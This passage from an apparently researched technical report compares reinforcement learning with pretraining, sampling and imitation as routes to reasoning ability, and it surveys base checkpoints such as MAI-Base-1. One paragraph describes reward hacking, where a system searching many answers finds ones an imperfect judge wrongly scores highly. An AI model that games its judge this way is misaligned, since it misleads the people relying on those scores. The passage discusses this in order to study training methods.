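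Even these discoveries depend on pretraining because of how RL samples attempts. Each update compared eight attempts at a puzzle. If the puzzle needs one correct move and the model plays it 3% of the time, the chance that at least one attempt finds it is 1 − 0.97^8, or about 22%. If the model plays it 0.1% of the time, the chance is below 1%. If all eight attempts fail, the puzzle provides no training signal. Pretraining and SFT therefore have to make the right move likely enough to be sampled occasionally before RL can make it common.

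RL also led the models to consider more alternatives at each point and better candidate moves, but they looked no further ahead, and continuations of more than five moves remained difficult. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect the format of the examples used in SFT.

The chess study repeated part of its work in ordinary language, using 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model taken after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Each checkpoint went through the same SFT and RL, on a pool of about 24,900 problems. Lower pretraining loss again predicted higher scores after RL, which makes it less likely that the result is specific to chess. But the test used only one model size, reported only pass@1 and did not look for the best split of compute. Its pretraining used about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of Grok 3's total.

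### Ord's case that RL is an inefficient use of compute

Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues from OpenAI's published charts that RL is a poor way to turn compute into ability. He compares it with inference compute, the compute a model uses while answering, which grows with the length of its reasoning. On OpenAI's o1 charts, 100 times as much inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase therefore added roughly 30 points for inference and 16 for RL. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times the compute. The later o3 chart is consistent with this, as scores rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

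Ord then extends the comparison to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. According to two earlier estimates, the equivalent increase in inference compute is about 1,000 times. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, the same gain would take a million times more RL compute. Ord calls this an educated guess. It is fragile because one of the two estimates comes from work on board games, and doubling the exponent magnifies any error in it.

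Ord's argument about cost doesn't depend on the millionfold figure. When RL compute rises from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, total compute rises only from 1.01 to 1.10 times pretraining compute, so the early gains added little to the cost of training. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached equal RL and pretraining compute in July 2025. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before RL could no longer be scaled up at little extra cost.

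He also thinks that most of RL's benefit comes from longer answers. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.6, which did not reason at length, with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably built from it. At equal length, Sonnet 3.7 did only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from using about 30 times as many tokens, which the user has to pay for with every question. o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, so ten times as much RL improved results only as much as reasoning for three times as long.

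One possible explanation, from Ord's earlier essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is that RL gives a model far less information per token than pretraining does. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit for a whole attempt, and it reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 10% success rate, it carries 0.47 bits. That information can be spread over thousands of tokens, since DeepSeek-R1 used 12,000 on a typical AIME problem and its updated version used 23,000.

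This explains why RL needs so much compute, but not why its curve is shallow. Suppose RL needs 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same amount. The RL curve then moves to the right by a factor of 10,000, but each further tenfold increase in compute still adds as many points as before. The slope falls only if RL teaches the model less per unit of compute as training goes on. Longer answers could cause this. If answer length rises in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute rises with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps, which halves the slope. Ord's figures imply a slope about a third of pretraining's, since he equates a millionfold increase in RL compute with a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, so longer answers would account for only part of the difference. A developer could limit answer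 length, but in Khatri and colleagues' experiments a tighter limit lowered the performance ceiling.

Critics reply that RL and inference are not really substitutes. A model with little RL may stop improving after a few thousand tokens of reasoning, even if its user pays for more, and RL lets it benefit from longer reasoning. Ord accepts that RL made long chains of thought useful. He and his critics disagree mostly about who pays. He doubts that RL can keep improving models at a fixed answer length, and expects further progress to raise running costs. Many customers may accept those costs if longer answers let a model finish a much more valuable task.

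Ord's estimate of the slope also rests mainly on one company's charts for one benchmark. Within a single ScaleRL curve, a model needs only about four times the compute to go from 20% to 80% of its possible gain (16^(1/1.92) ≈ 4.2). That isn't directly comparable with Ord's factor of 10,000, because it measures progress towards a ceiling on one set of problems. OpenAI's long, shallow line may combine several such curves, as its engineers changed the problems, the answer lengths and the base model. If so, better training recipes could make the line steeper.

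Models have improved since Ord wrote. Moonshot's July 2026 launch post for *Kimi K3* lists two coding benchmarks on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5, with 73 against 67 on DeepSWE and 39 against 14 on SWE Marathon. These scores don't settle the argument, because the table gives no figures for RL, pretraining or answer length.

### Why developers still want better pretrained models

A developer that thought only RL mattered could keep the same base model and spend all its new compute on RL, as Cursor did between Composer 1 and Composer 1.5. According to Neurohive, Moonshot's engineers instead expected gains from better RL to reach a limit if base models stayed the same size, so they built Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot's launch post says its models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months.

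The results are consistent with the engineers' argument. Kimi K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE and 42 on SWE Marathon, while GLM-5.2, the only other open model in Moonshot's comparison, scored 46.2 and 13. The gap was much smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where Kimi K3 scored 93.5 and GLM-5.2 scored 91.2. But the abstract of the *Kimi K3* report also describes a new architecture and better data, and Moonshot published no version that applied the new RL to the old base model. The launch is therefore better evidence of what one developer believes than of how much pretraining contributed. Moonshot also concedes that Kimi K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

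The controlled experiments are more persuasive, and they support the same conclusion. The larger model in Khatri and colleagues' work had a higher performance ceiling, and in both chess and mathematics, lower pretraining loss led to higher scores after RL. A developer who cares only about the finished reasoning model therefore still has good reason to improve the base model. In the chess experiments, the best amount of pretraining data was also close to what a developer would choose to minimise prediction error alone, so a laboratory preparing for RL would build much the same base model as one that wanted only a good predictor. The two aims may diverge for real language models, because developers now fill mid-training with reasoning traces and agentic data, which may do little to improve predictions about the wider world.

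Non-RL models should thus keep improving as long as laboratories invest in pretraining, but they may still fall further behind RL-trained models. In the worked example from the chess results, better pretraining raised the score without RL from 6% to 10%, while the gap with the RL-trained model widened from 8 points to 14.

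## Getting reasoning from a model without reward training

Better pretraining raises a non-RL model's scores, but in the chess study RL raised them much further. That gap matters less if other methods can also close it. If RL mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, a user could also reach them by sampling many answers and checking them, favouring answers to which the model assigns high probability, or training the model to imitate worked reasoning. All three can help on short problems with definite answers. On long tasks with tools, they look much weaker or have not been properly tested.

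### Whether RL draws out ability or creates it

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning about images. Their mathematics tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually went ahead as attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, one of six mathematics benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

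*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) found the same convergence in newer models, using 120 problems from four years of AIME. The table gives both teams' percentages for RL with the GRPO algorithm.

| Model and problems | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, after RL | Pass@256, base | Pass@256, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Omni-MATH (Yue and colleagues) | 10.2 | 25.1 | 69.1 | 68.3 |
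| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 (Yue and colleagues) | 34.5 | 74.4 | 96.2 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.3 | 19.8 | 61.6 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME (Zhang and colleagues) | 19.8 | 28.3 | 68.3 | 66.8 |

Yue and colleagues conclude that RL narrows the range of problems a model can solve, but their Omni-MATH results clearly support this only for longer training. Early in training, the RL-trained and base models perform about equally, and three of the six RL algorithms tested scored slightly higher than the base model at pass@256. After 450 steps of GRPO, pass@1 had risen to 28.3%, but pass@256 had fallen to 63.9%, five points below the base model.

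Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 256 times would have a 23% chance of hitting the right one at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. Excluding one ambiguous case, they found that the base model had produced at least one valid solution to five of six problems, and the RL-trained model to four. The base model also solved 23 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024 at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

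Other researchers think RL does create new ability. Zhang and colleagues cite two such works. *ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), claims that prolonged RL expands what a model can reason through, and a study by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) claims that models learn new skills in RL by composing old ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the usual limits of RL to the lack of training signal from problems the model never solves, and argues that better-ordered training problems could take the model further. Yue and colleagues themselves left open whether much larger RL runs would overtake the base model.

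The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because whether an ability counts as "new" depends on how many attempts the model gets. A language model gives every text some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would write any solution. Suppose a problem needs five skills, and a model applies each correctly 20% of the time. It gets all five right in 0.03% of attempts, so 256 attempts give it only an 8% chance of at least one success. If RL raises each skill to 80%, the model succeeds on 33% of single attempts. RL has only strengthened existing skills in this example, but within a realistic number of attempts, the model can do something new.

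Zhang and colleagues measured how few changes to a base model's output are needed to improve its reasoning. They ran a base model and its RL-trained version side by side on the same text. Where the two models' top choices for the next token differed, the researchers used the RL-trained model's choice, and everywhere else they sampled from the base model. Only about 4% of tokens came from the RL-trained model, but pass@1 on the AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL-trained model's 19.3%. Just making the base model start with "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual first word, raised pass@1 to 13.2%. However, forcing the word "Wait" into answers by a fixed rule lowered accuracy to 4.5%.

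The base model can therefore write almost all of a good solution, but it needs a few choices made at the right points, and simple rules don't supply them. The hybrid still depends on RL, because the RL-trained model has to run at every step.

### Sampling many answers and checking them

The simplest substitute is to sample k answers independently, run a checker on each, and return one that passes. The checker might be a set of software tests or a program that verifies proofs. If each answer has probability p of being right, then:

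chance of at least one right answer = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 5% of the time has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Generating 50 answers takes about fifty times as much compute as generating one, but a user who stops at the first success generates only about 18 of them on average. If the model is right 0.1% of the time, 50 attempts have only a 5% chance of including a success, and reaching 92% takes more than 2,500 attempts.

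This only helps if the user can recognise the right answer, which rules out most forecasts.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so applying it to a benchmark average can give misleading results. Qwen3-4B's base model has an average pass@1 of 10.3% on the AIME problems. If it had that chance on every problem, it would solve 82% of them within 16 attempts. It actually solves 31%, because it does fairly well on some problems and almost never solves others. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier work in which the share of problems solved rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues' figures loosely fit this pattern, with each fourfold increase in attempts adding 10 to 18 percentage points.

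With a perfect checker, the extra computation needed to run the base model can be modest. On the AIME problems, the base model solved 20.8% in four attempts, slightly more than the RL-trained model solved in one. The four attempts used only about twice as many tokens, because the base model's answers averaged about 3,200 tokens and the RL-trained model's about 6,500. When the RL-trained model also had four attempts, it solved 29.6%, and the base model needed about 16 attempts to match that, again using about twice as many tokens.

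A user without a checker can sample several answers and take a vote, choosing the most common one. Averaged over the four AIME years, the most common of 16 base-model answers was right 16.7% of the time, compared with 10% for a single answer and 30% when a perfect checker chose from the 16. Voting recovered about 70% of the gain from RL but used eight times as many tokens as a single answer from the RL-trained model. These averages are noisy because each year has only 30 problems. Voting also requires answers short enough to compare, such as numbers, so it is hard to use for tasks like writing a policy memo.

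Another option is to train a second model as a judge and choose the answer it scores highest. The survey warns that this can produce reward hacking, in which an answer gets the highest score because of the judge's mistakes. The more answers the system samples, the more likely it is to find one that the judge wrongly scores highly. The model that writes the answers is still a non-RL model, but the whole system now searches for high scores from an imperfect judge, which is part of what worried Bengio and colleagues about reward training.

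### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed a method that needs no checker, judge or training. It favours answers that already have a high probability under the base model. The method is designed to sample each complete answer x in proportion to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the base model's probability of x and α is usually 4. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely.

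A common shortcut, low-temperature sampling, applies the same power to each token separately, which can give very different results. Suppose a model can begin an answer in two ways. The first leads to a single complete answer with probability 0.4, and the second leads to two answers with probability 0.3 each. With a power of 4, low-temperature sampling compares the openings, 0.4^4 against 0.6^4, and chooses the second 84% of the time. Power sampling compares the complete answers, 0.4^4 against 0.3^4 + 0.3^4, and chooses the first 61% of the time. It therefore avoids openings that have a high total probability but lead only to unlikely answers.

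Nobody can list all possible answers to calculate these probabilities, so Karan and Du approximate them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. The model extends its answer by a block of 192 tokens, using low-temperature sampling.
2. The software picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The software compares the two versions. It accepts the new one with probability min(1, [p(new)^α / p(old)^α] × [q(old) / q(new)]), where q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce that version from the other.
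4. After ten such rewrites, the software fixes the text as the start of the next stage and returns to the first step.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved with a single final answer. HumanEval has 164 short programming problems, whereas the RL training covered only mathematics.

| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
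| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

Low temperature alone accounts for much of the improvement in these results and needs no extra compute. On MATH500, it gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B two-thirds of the gain that RL does, while power sampling gives 87%. Karan and Du's most striking result, a 60-point lead over RL on HumanEval, comes from a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. That model had already been instruction-tuned, and RL on mathematics cut its coding score from 21% to 13%.

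The method did much worse when Zhang and colleagues tried it. On MATH500, it recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from RL for three pairs of models. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain. The share of AIME answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12% to 22%, and more of them ended in repetition. Zhang and colleagues measured gains from a stronger baseline, because their ordinary sampling already used a lowered temperature. This explains only part of the difference, since Karan and Du's method still recovered about 60% of the remaining gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B when measured from a low-temperature baseline.

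Power sampling is also expensive, because each rewrite replaces half of the text so far on average. With N rewrites per block, a block length of B and an answer length of T:

tokens generated ≈ N × T² / (4B)

For the 679-token answers in Karan and Du's MATH500 test, this takes 8.84 times as much compute as writing the answer once. At the same settings, a 6,500-token answer, the RL-trained model's average length on AIME, would take about 85 times as much compute as writing that answer once. Larger blocks reduce the compute but generally require more rewrites per block.

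Later methods need less compute. *Power-SMC* (2026) keeps many partial answers going at once and regularly replaces the weak ones with copies of the strong ones. It matches or beats the original sampler in 13 of 16 comparisons and runs 7 to 40 times faster. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training a model to imitate its own power samples. The trained model often keeps the improvement under ordinary sampling, so the developer does the extra computation once, during training, instead of for every question.

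Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that these samplers succeed only because they find likely answers, and that they don't really approximate the power distribution. On MATH500, the Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 63.1% with low-temperature sampling and 70.6% with Power-SMC. It scored 70.0% with their own procedure, which ran 16 answers in parallel and regularly copied the four most likely. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) finds that choosing the most likely of 32 finished answers works consistently worse than power sampling. The two teams may have measured likelihood differently. Total probability favours short answers, and in Talwar and colleagues' test it scored 62.6%, against 67.2% for average probability per token.

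Talwar and colleagues also show that the power distribution is exactly the target of a kind of RL that rewards the model's own log-probability and penalizes drift from the base model. A developer could reach this distribution by sampling, imitation or reward training, and the resulting model would count as non-RL unless they used reward training. When Talwar and colleagues tried reward training on the Qwen2.5-7B base model, it collapsed into very short answers. Samplers that use less compute avoid this collapse partly because they don't sample accurately from the power distribution.

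The deeper problem is that a likely answer can be wrong. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) compares plain voting among eight answers with voting that gives likelier answers more weight. The weighted vote did worse in all six tests on mathematics and physics problems, by up to 18.5 points, though it helped two of three models with coding. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested 20 problems and reports that the best exponent varies from question to question even within MATH500.

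Power sampling may make forecasts worse. Suppose a model that answers immediately gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%. With α = 4, it would say "yes" 97% of the time. If 70% was the right forecast, sharpening has made the model overconfident. Karan and Du ran only one test without checkable answers, AlpacaEval 2.0, which used another model to judge general helpfulness and provides no evidence about forecasts.

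### Imitating an RL-trained model

The third substitute changes the weights, but through imitation rather than reward. A developer asks an RL-trained model to solve many problems and keeps its written reasoning. The developer then uses SFT to train a base model to predict that reasoning token by token. Afterwards, the newly trained model writes its own long chains of thought.

DeepSeek used its R1 model as a teacher in this way. Yue and colleagues compared one of the students, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it started from. The student's pass@k was well above the original's at every number of attempts tested, while a version trained directly with RL lost its lead as attempts increased. This is evidence that imitation can add abilities that would be hard to draw out of the base model by repeated sampling. But the comparison covers only one student, and what it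 learned came from a stronger teacher.

*K2-V2* (2025) describes a larger model whose developers stopped at SFT. A team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence pretrained the 70-billion-parameter model on about 12 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. The team added examples of planning, deduction and backtracking during mid-training, then used a short SFT stage to teach tool use and different levels of reasoning effort. They report that the model outperforms Qwen2.5-72B, approaches the much larger Qwen3-235B and competes with larger models tuned for reasoning. These are the developers' own comparisons, but they suggest a well-resourced public institution can build a capable reasoning model without a reward stage. Such a model is non-RL at least under the loose definition.

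A student model trained by imitation takes little compute to run because it answers each question once, though it still spends compute on long answers, as its teacher does. Training also takes little compute. If each trace averaged 10,000 tokens, for instance, Microsoft AI's restart from about a million traces would have taken about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or one three-thousandth of the model's pretraining compute.

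This low cost excludes the RL used to train the teacher. The teacher's developer must also make its full reasoning available, which a commercial company may refuse to do. The student learns mainly what the traces contain, so it will learn little about diplomacy from a teacher that had little RL outside mathematics and code. It may also copy the teacher's habits along with its skills, which makes it an awkward choice for anyone who distrusts reward training.

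A developer could avoid using an outside teacher by sampling answers from its own base model and training on those that pass a check. But this amounts to giving the model's own attempts a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. Anyone who avoids RL because it trains a model towards results probably has the same reason to avoid this method.

### Long tasks with tools

Almost all of this evidence comes from problems that a model answers in a single response. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested models that could search a small collection of documents up to five times per attempt. Some questions needed two searches in order, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. They counted how many of 100 such questions each version of a 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 64 attempts. The starting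 model solved 77, the version trained with RL solved 81, and a version trained by SFT on the same 200 problems solved 73.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do, unlike in mathematics. But compared with the starting model, the RL agent gained only five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. The lead over SFT is firmer, with nine questions gained and one lost, a result that would occur about 2% of the time on the same test. They also started from an instruction-trained model, not a true base model. The SFT examples came from the dataset's annotations, not from a capable RL-trained agent, so SFT's poor result doesn't show that imitating such an agent would fail.

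A task with two searches is very short by the standards of software engineering or research, and repeated sampling works much less well as tasks get longer. If an agent takes the right step 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it completes a 50-step task in 8% of attempts and a 200-step task in about one attempt in 28,000. Real agents can often correct their errors, but noticing and correcting errors is one of the skills a base model may lack.

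Each new attempt also has to start from a clean state. A user can reset a test copy of a codebase, but can't unsend an email or repeat a week of laboratory work. Power sampling has the same problem, because whenever the model rewrites an earlier step, the software has to rerun every later tool call. Even without tools, the compute power sampling needs grows with the square of the answer's length. Neither Karan and Du nor Zhang and colleagues tested it on tasks with tools.

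Imitation looks more promising for this kind of work. Microsoft AI and DeepSeek both used it to combine the skills of their specialist models, so they evidently expect it to transfer some skill at long tasks. But both then applied more RL, which makes it hard to tell how much of the final ability imitation alone would have provided.

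## Base checkpoints inside reasoning-model pipelines

RL starts from a base model, as repeated sampling and imitation do. A network with random weights picks tokens almost uniformly. With the 200,019-token vocabulary that Microsoft AI used, it would write a given five-token answer about once in 3 × 10^26 attempts, so it would never earn a reward to learn from. Developers therefore pretrain first, which produces a set of weights that no reward has altered. Each time a developer trains a new foundation for its reasoning models, it gets an up-to-date predictor without paying to build one separately, though people outside the company may be unable to use it and it may have learned from a good deal of AI-written text.

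### MAI-Base-1

MAI-Base-1, the base checkpoint under MAI-Thinking-1, is an unusually well-documented example. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. It uses about 35 billion of its roughly 1 trillion parameters for each token. It was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, then mid-trained on 3.55 trillion tokens from the same corpus. For mid-training, the team filtered the corpus more strictly, for instance by favouring documents that contain analysis over those that mostly state facts, but added no reasoning traces or other model-written text.

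RL began directly from this checkpoint. The first prompt described an assistant that thinks before it answers, and specified separate tags for the reasoning and the answer. The team limited attempts to about 8,000 tokens at first, then doubled the limit in steps to 128,000. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. The failure of RL on Llama models had suggested that a base model needs reasoning-heavy mid-training first. MAI-Base-1's training text contained plenty of worked reasoning, but people had written it, as far as Microsoft AI could ensure.

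The team judged the base model by how well it predicted text it had never seen, using this measure:

bits per byte = −(sum of log2 of the probability given to each actual token) / (length of the text in bytes)

Lower scores are better, and dividing by bytes makes them comparable across models with different vocabularies. Microsoft AI commissioned three of the test sets from outside vendors and took the fourth from the private source code of its training software, so none of them should appear in any model's training data.

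| Base model | Parameters, active / total | Code | Questions and answers | Science and technology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 0.2594 | 0.4627 | 0.4386 | 0.4280 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37B / 685B | 0.2505 | 0.4549 | 0.4149 | 0.4075 |
| Microsoft's previous base | 23B / 612B | 0.2483 | 0.4511 | 0.4133 | 0.3937 |
| Kimi K2 | 32B / 1T | 0.2478 | 0.4459 | 0.4038 | 0.3853 |
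| MAI-Base-1 | 35B / 1T | 0.2441 | 0.4421 | 0.3978 | 0.3844 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49B / 1.6T | 0.2401 | 0.4344 | 0.3939 | 0.3788 |

These small differences add up over a passage. On 1,000 bytes of the science text, MAI-Base-1 needs 397.8 bits and Kimi K2 needs 403.8, so MAI-Base-1 gives the true passage 64 (2^6) times the probability that Kimi K2 does. DeepSeek V4 Pro gives it about 15 times the probability that MAI-Base-1 does. Predictors are also improving from one generation to the next. MAI-Base-1 beat Microsoft's previous base model by about 2% to 4%, although both were pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek's newer model beat its older one by 4% to 7%.

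The DeepSeek V4 Pro comparison is less certain than the others because Microsoft AI cites a repository without "Base" in its name, whereas its links for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 both include the word. If the V4 Pro weights had been through RL, the true base would probably predict text even better, since RL tends to shift a model's predictions away from ordinary text.

Microsoft's team prefers this measure to exam scores because base models often lose marks over format, such as failing to put an answer in a required box. But it reports exam scores for the finished model, so we can't tell from these results how much of MAI-Thinking-1's ability its base already had, or whether the base would give good advice.

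The team also built MAI-Base-1 to suit the RL that would follow. They chose the mix of training data to minimise a weighted score in which code counts for 50%, science and mathematics for 35%, general knowledge for 10% and other languages for 5%. The run used only 4.5 trillion of the 8.1 trillion available tokens of general web text. The team kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, higher than usual at the end of pretraining because this improved results after RL. A developer that wanted the best forecaster would probably have chosen differently on all these points.

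Microsoft's team had practical reasons to keep its base checkpoints. When an RL run collapsed, they restarted from a mid-trained checkpoint because the run's weights were often damaged many steps before scores fell. They also used saved reasoning traces to transfer progress to newer base models.

Microsoft AI has not announced public access to MAI-Base-1. Its *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, updated in August 2026, offers only the finished reasoning model, in public preview on the company's Foundry platform. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) lists three other hosting services and promises that developers will be able to tune the weights. The tuning service he describes relies on RL in the customer's own working environment, which would move a model further from its base. A secondary source, systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*, notes that most current MAI checkpoints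 cannot be downloaded.

### Which developers publish base weights

Moonshot AI, by contrast, released the base weights of Kimi K2. Its Hugging Face page, *Kimi K2 Base*, gives instructions for running them on one's own machines. Other developers differ in whether they release base weights, and their choice sometimes changes from one model to the next.

| Developer | Model | Are base weights public? | Detail |
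|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 | Yes | Part of a fully open release |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | Yes | 1 trillion parameters |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Unclear | Finished model released |
| DeepSeek | V3.2-Exp | Yes | Separate base repository |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Unclear | Microsoft AI treats the public weights as a base |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Yes | |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B | Yes | |
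| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | Yes | 2025 model, since succeeded |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | Yes | 2025 model, since succeeded |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | Some sizes | 4B and 8B public, 32B withheld |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | No | Only post-trained weights released |
| Microsoft | MAI-Base-1 | No | Finished model available through hosting services |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Flagship GPT, Claude and Gemini models | No | Finished models available through the companies' services |

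A release of "open weights" often includes only the finished model. The *Kimi K3* abstract announces the release of the full model weights, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* also lists software for fast attention calculations, communication between chips and running agents. Neither mentions a base checkpoint. If Moonshot has kept the K3 base private, its published base is still the 1-trillion-parameter one from Kimi K2, while its published reasoning model has 2.8 trillion parameters.

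When developers withhold base weights, outside researchers have to work with older base models. Alibaba had not released the base of its largest Qwen3 model, so when Moonshot AI compared Kimi K2's base with other open base models, it used Qwen2.5-72B, from the previous generation. Comparisons between the best public base model and the best public reasoning model have the same problem. The measured gap may partly reflect which models developers chose to publish, and it may be larger than the gap a laboratory would find by comparing a reasoning model with the base it was trained from.

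### Old bases under new products

Developers don't always train a new base model for a new product. Analysts think OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the base model of GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. OpenAI has not published the lineage of these models, so this is an inference. If they are right, the base model was at least fifteen months old when GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

Other developers have documented similar reuse, for example in Cursor's Composer models and DeepSeek-V3.2. The non-RL counterpart of any of these products might therefore be a predictor with much the same abilities as the previous one. But if a base from 2024 could support a leading product in 2025, its age alone doesn't show that it was weak.

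A base checkpoint's age matters more for knowledge of recent events. MAI-Base-1's training data includes public code up to June 2025, web pages up to September 2025, PDFs up to December 2025, and books and journals up to March 2026. When Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) appeared in November 2026, the company's site still listed MAI Thinking 1 as its reasoning model, and the newest web text in the base's training data was fourteen months old. A reasoning model can make up for this with a search tool, but a plain predictor is limited to its training text and the user's prompt.

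A developer can update an old base with more next-token training on recent text. Training on 300 billion tokens would take about 1% of the compute used to pretrain MAI-Base-1. Switching to a newer base has also become easier, because a developer can use saved traces to carry over the results of earlier RL.

### Reasoning traces in mid-training

Base checkpoints that haven't been trained on reasoning traces are already becoming less common, even among published ones, because models such as Olmo 3 and Solar Open include these traces in mid-training. A developer can leave out SFT on traces, but mid-training happens before the base checkpoint exists.

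The simplest remedy is to save the weights before training on the traces. That earlier checkpoint lacks whatever else mid-training would have added, including the ability to read long documents. Microsoft's experiments with small models suggest that a developer could add this ability with relatively little training. The team took a model mid-trained on sequences of 32,000 tokens and extended it to 256,000 with about 100 billion further tokens. The extended model predicted 128,000-token stretches of code as well as a model mid-trained at that length for a trillion tokens. Most of the improvement came in the first 1% to 10% of the extension.

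A developer could therefore copy the weights before adding traces and train the copy briefly on ordinary long documents. This would produce a predictor free of such traces for a small fraction of the cost of a new model. The longest-context stage of MAI-Base-1, for example, used 0.5% as many tokens as its pretraining. The copy would lack the benefits that presumably lead developers to include traces.

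Microsoft AI had commercial reasons to keep model-generated text out of its base model. The company argues that imitating another model adds abilities faster but ties the new model to the other's design. It also markets its models to businesses as trained on traceable data. Other companies whose customers care about provenance may follow, even if they have no interest in predictors as a safety measure. But the policy is mainly a refusal to copy other companies' models, and Microsoft's team trained on its own models' reasoning traces once the base was finished.

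### AI-written text in the pretraining data

A developer that doesn't deliberately add model output to its training data can still collect a lot of it by accident. Microsoft's team ran an AI-text detector over the web pages it had collected, checked suspicious sites by hand and removed those with extensive AI-generated content. The team also excluded Hugging Face, which hosts many datasets of model output, though its stated purpose was to keep test questions out of the training data.

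Despite these precautions, MAI-Base-1 probably learned from a fair amount of AI-written code, even though its corpus is described as human-generated. The detailed account of the data describes the AI detector only for web pages. The filters listed for GitHub code remove files that ordinary software generates automatically, such as build outputs, but don't target code written by language models. Code made up 55% of the pretraining tokens and ran to June 2025, by which time many programmers were using AI assistants.

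The test sets behind the weighted score included transcripts of people talking and coding with earlier models. Microsoft's team didn't train the base on these transcripts, but they chose its data mix partly for how well the resulting model would predict them.

Hubinger and colleagues worried that a predictor might predict an AI's output when its user wants a human's. The risk added by AI text that enters the training data accidentally probably depends on the text's subject. A model trained on many AI-written sorting functions may be no worse at predicting whether a government will fall. AI-written news analysis is a more serious problem, because a forecasting model would learn from it directly.

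A developer could avoid most AI text by using only documents from before chatbots became popular in late 2022. But the resulting model would lack information about the years since, which is what a forecaster needs most. As a compromise, the developer could train mainly on older text and add recent material from sources with known human authors. This would lose much of the breadth that makes pretraining useful, and the loss would grow each year.

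### RL during pretraining

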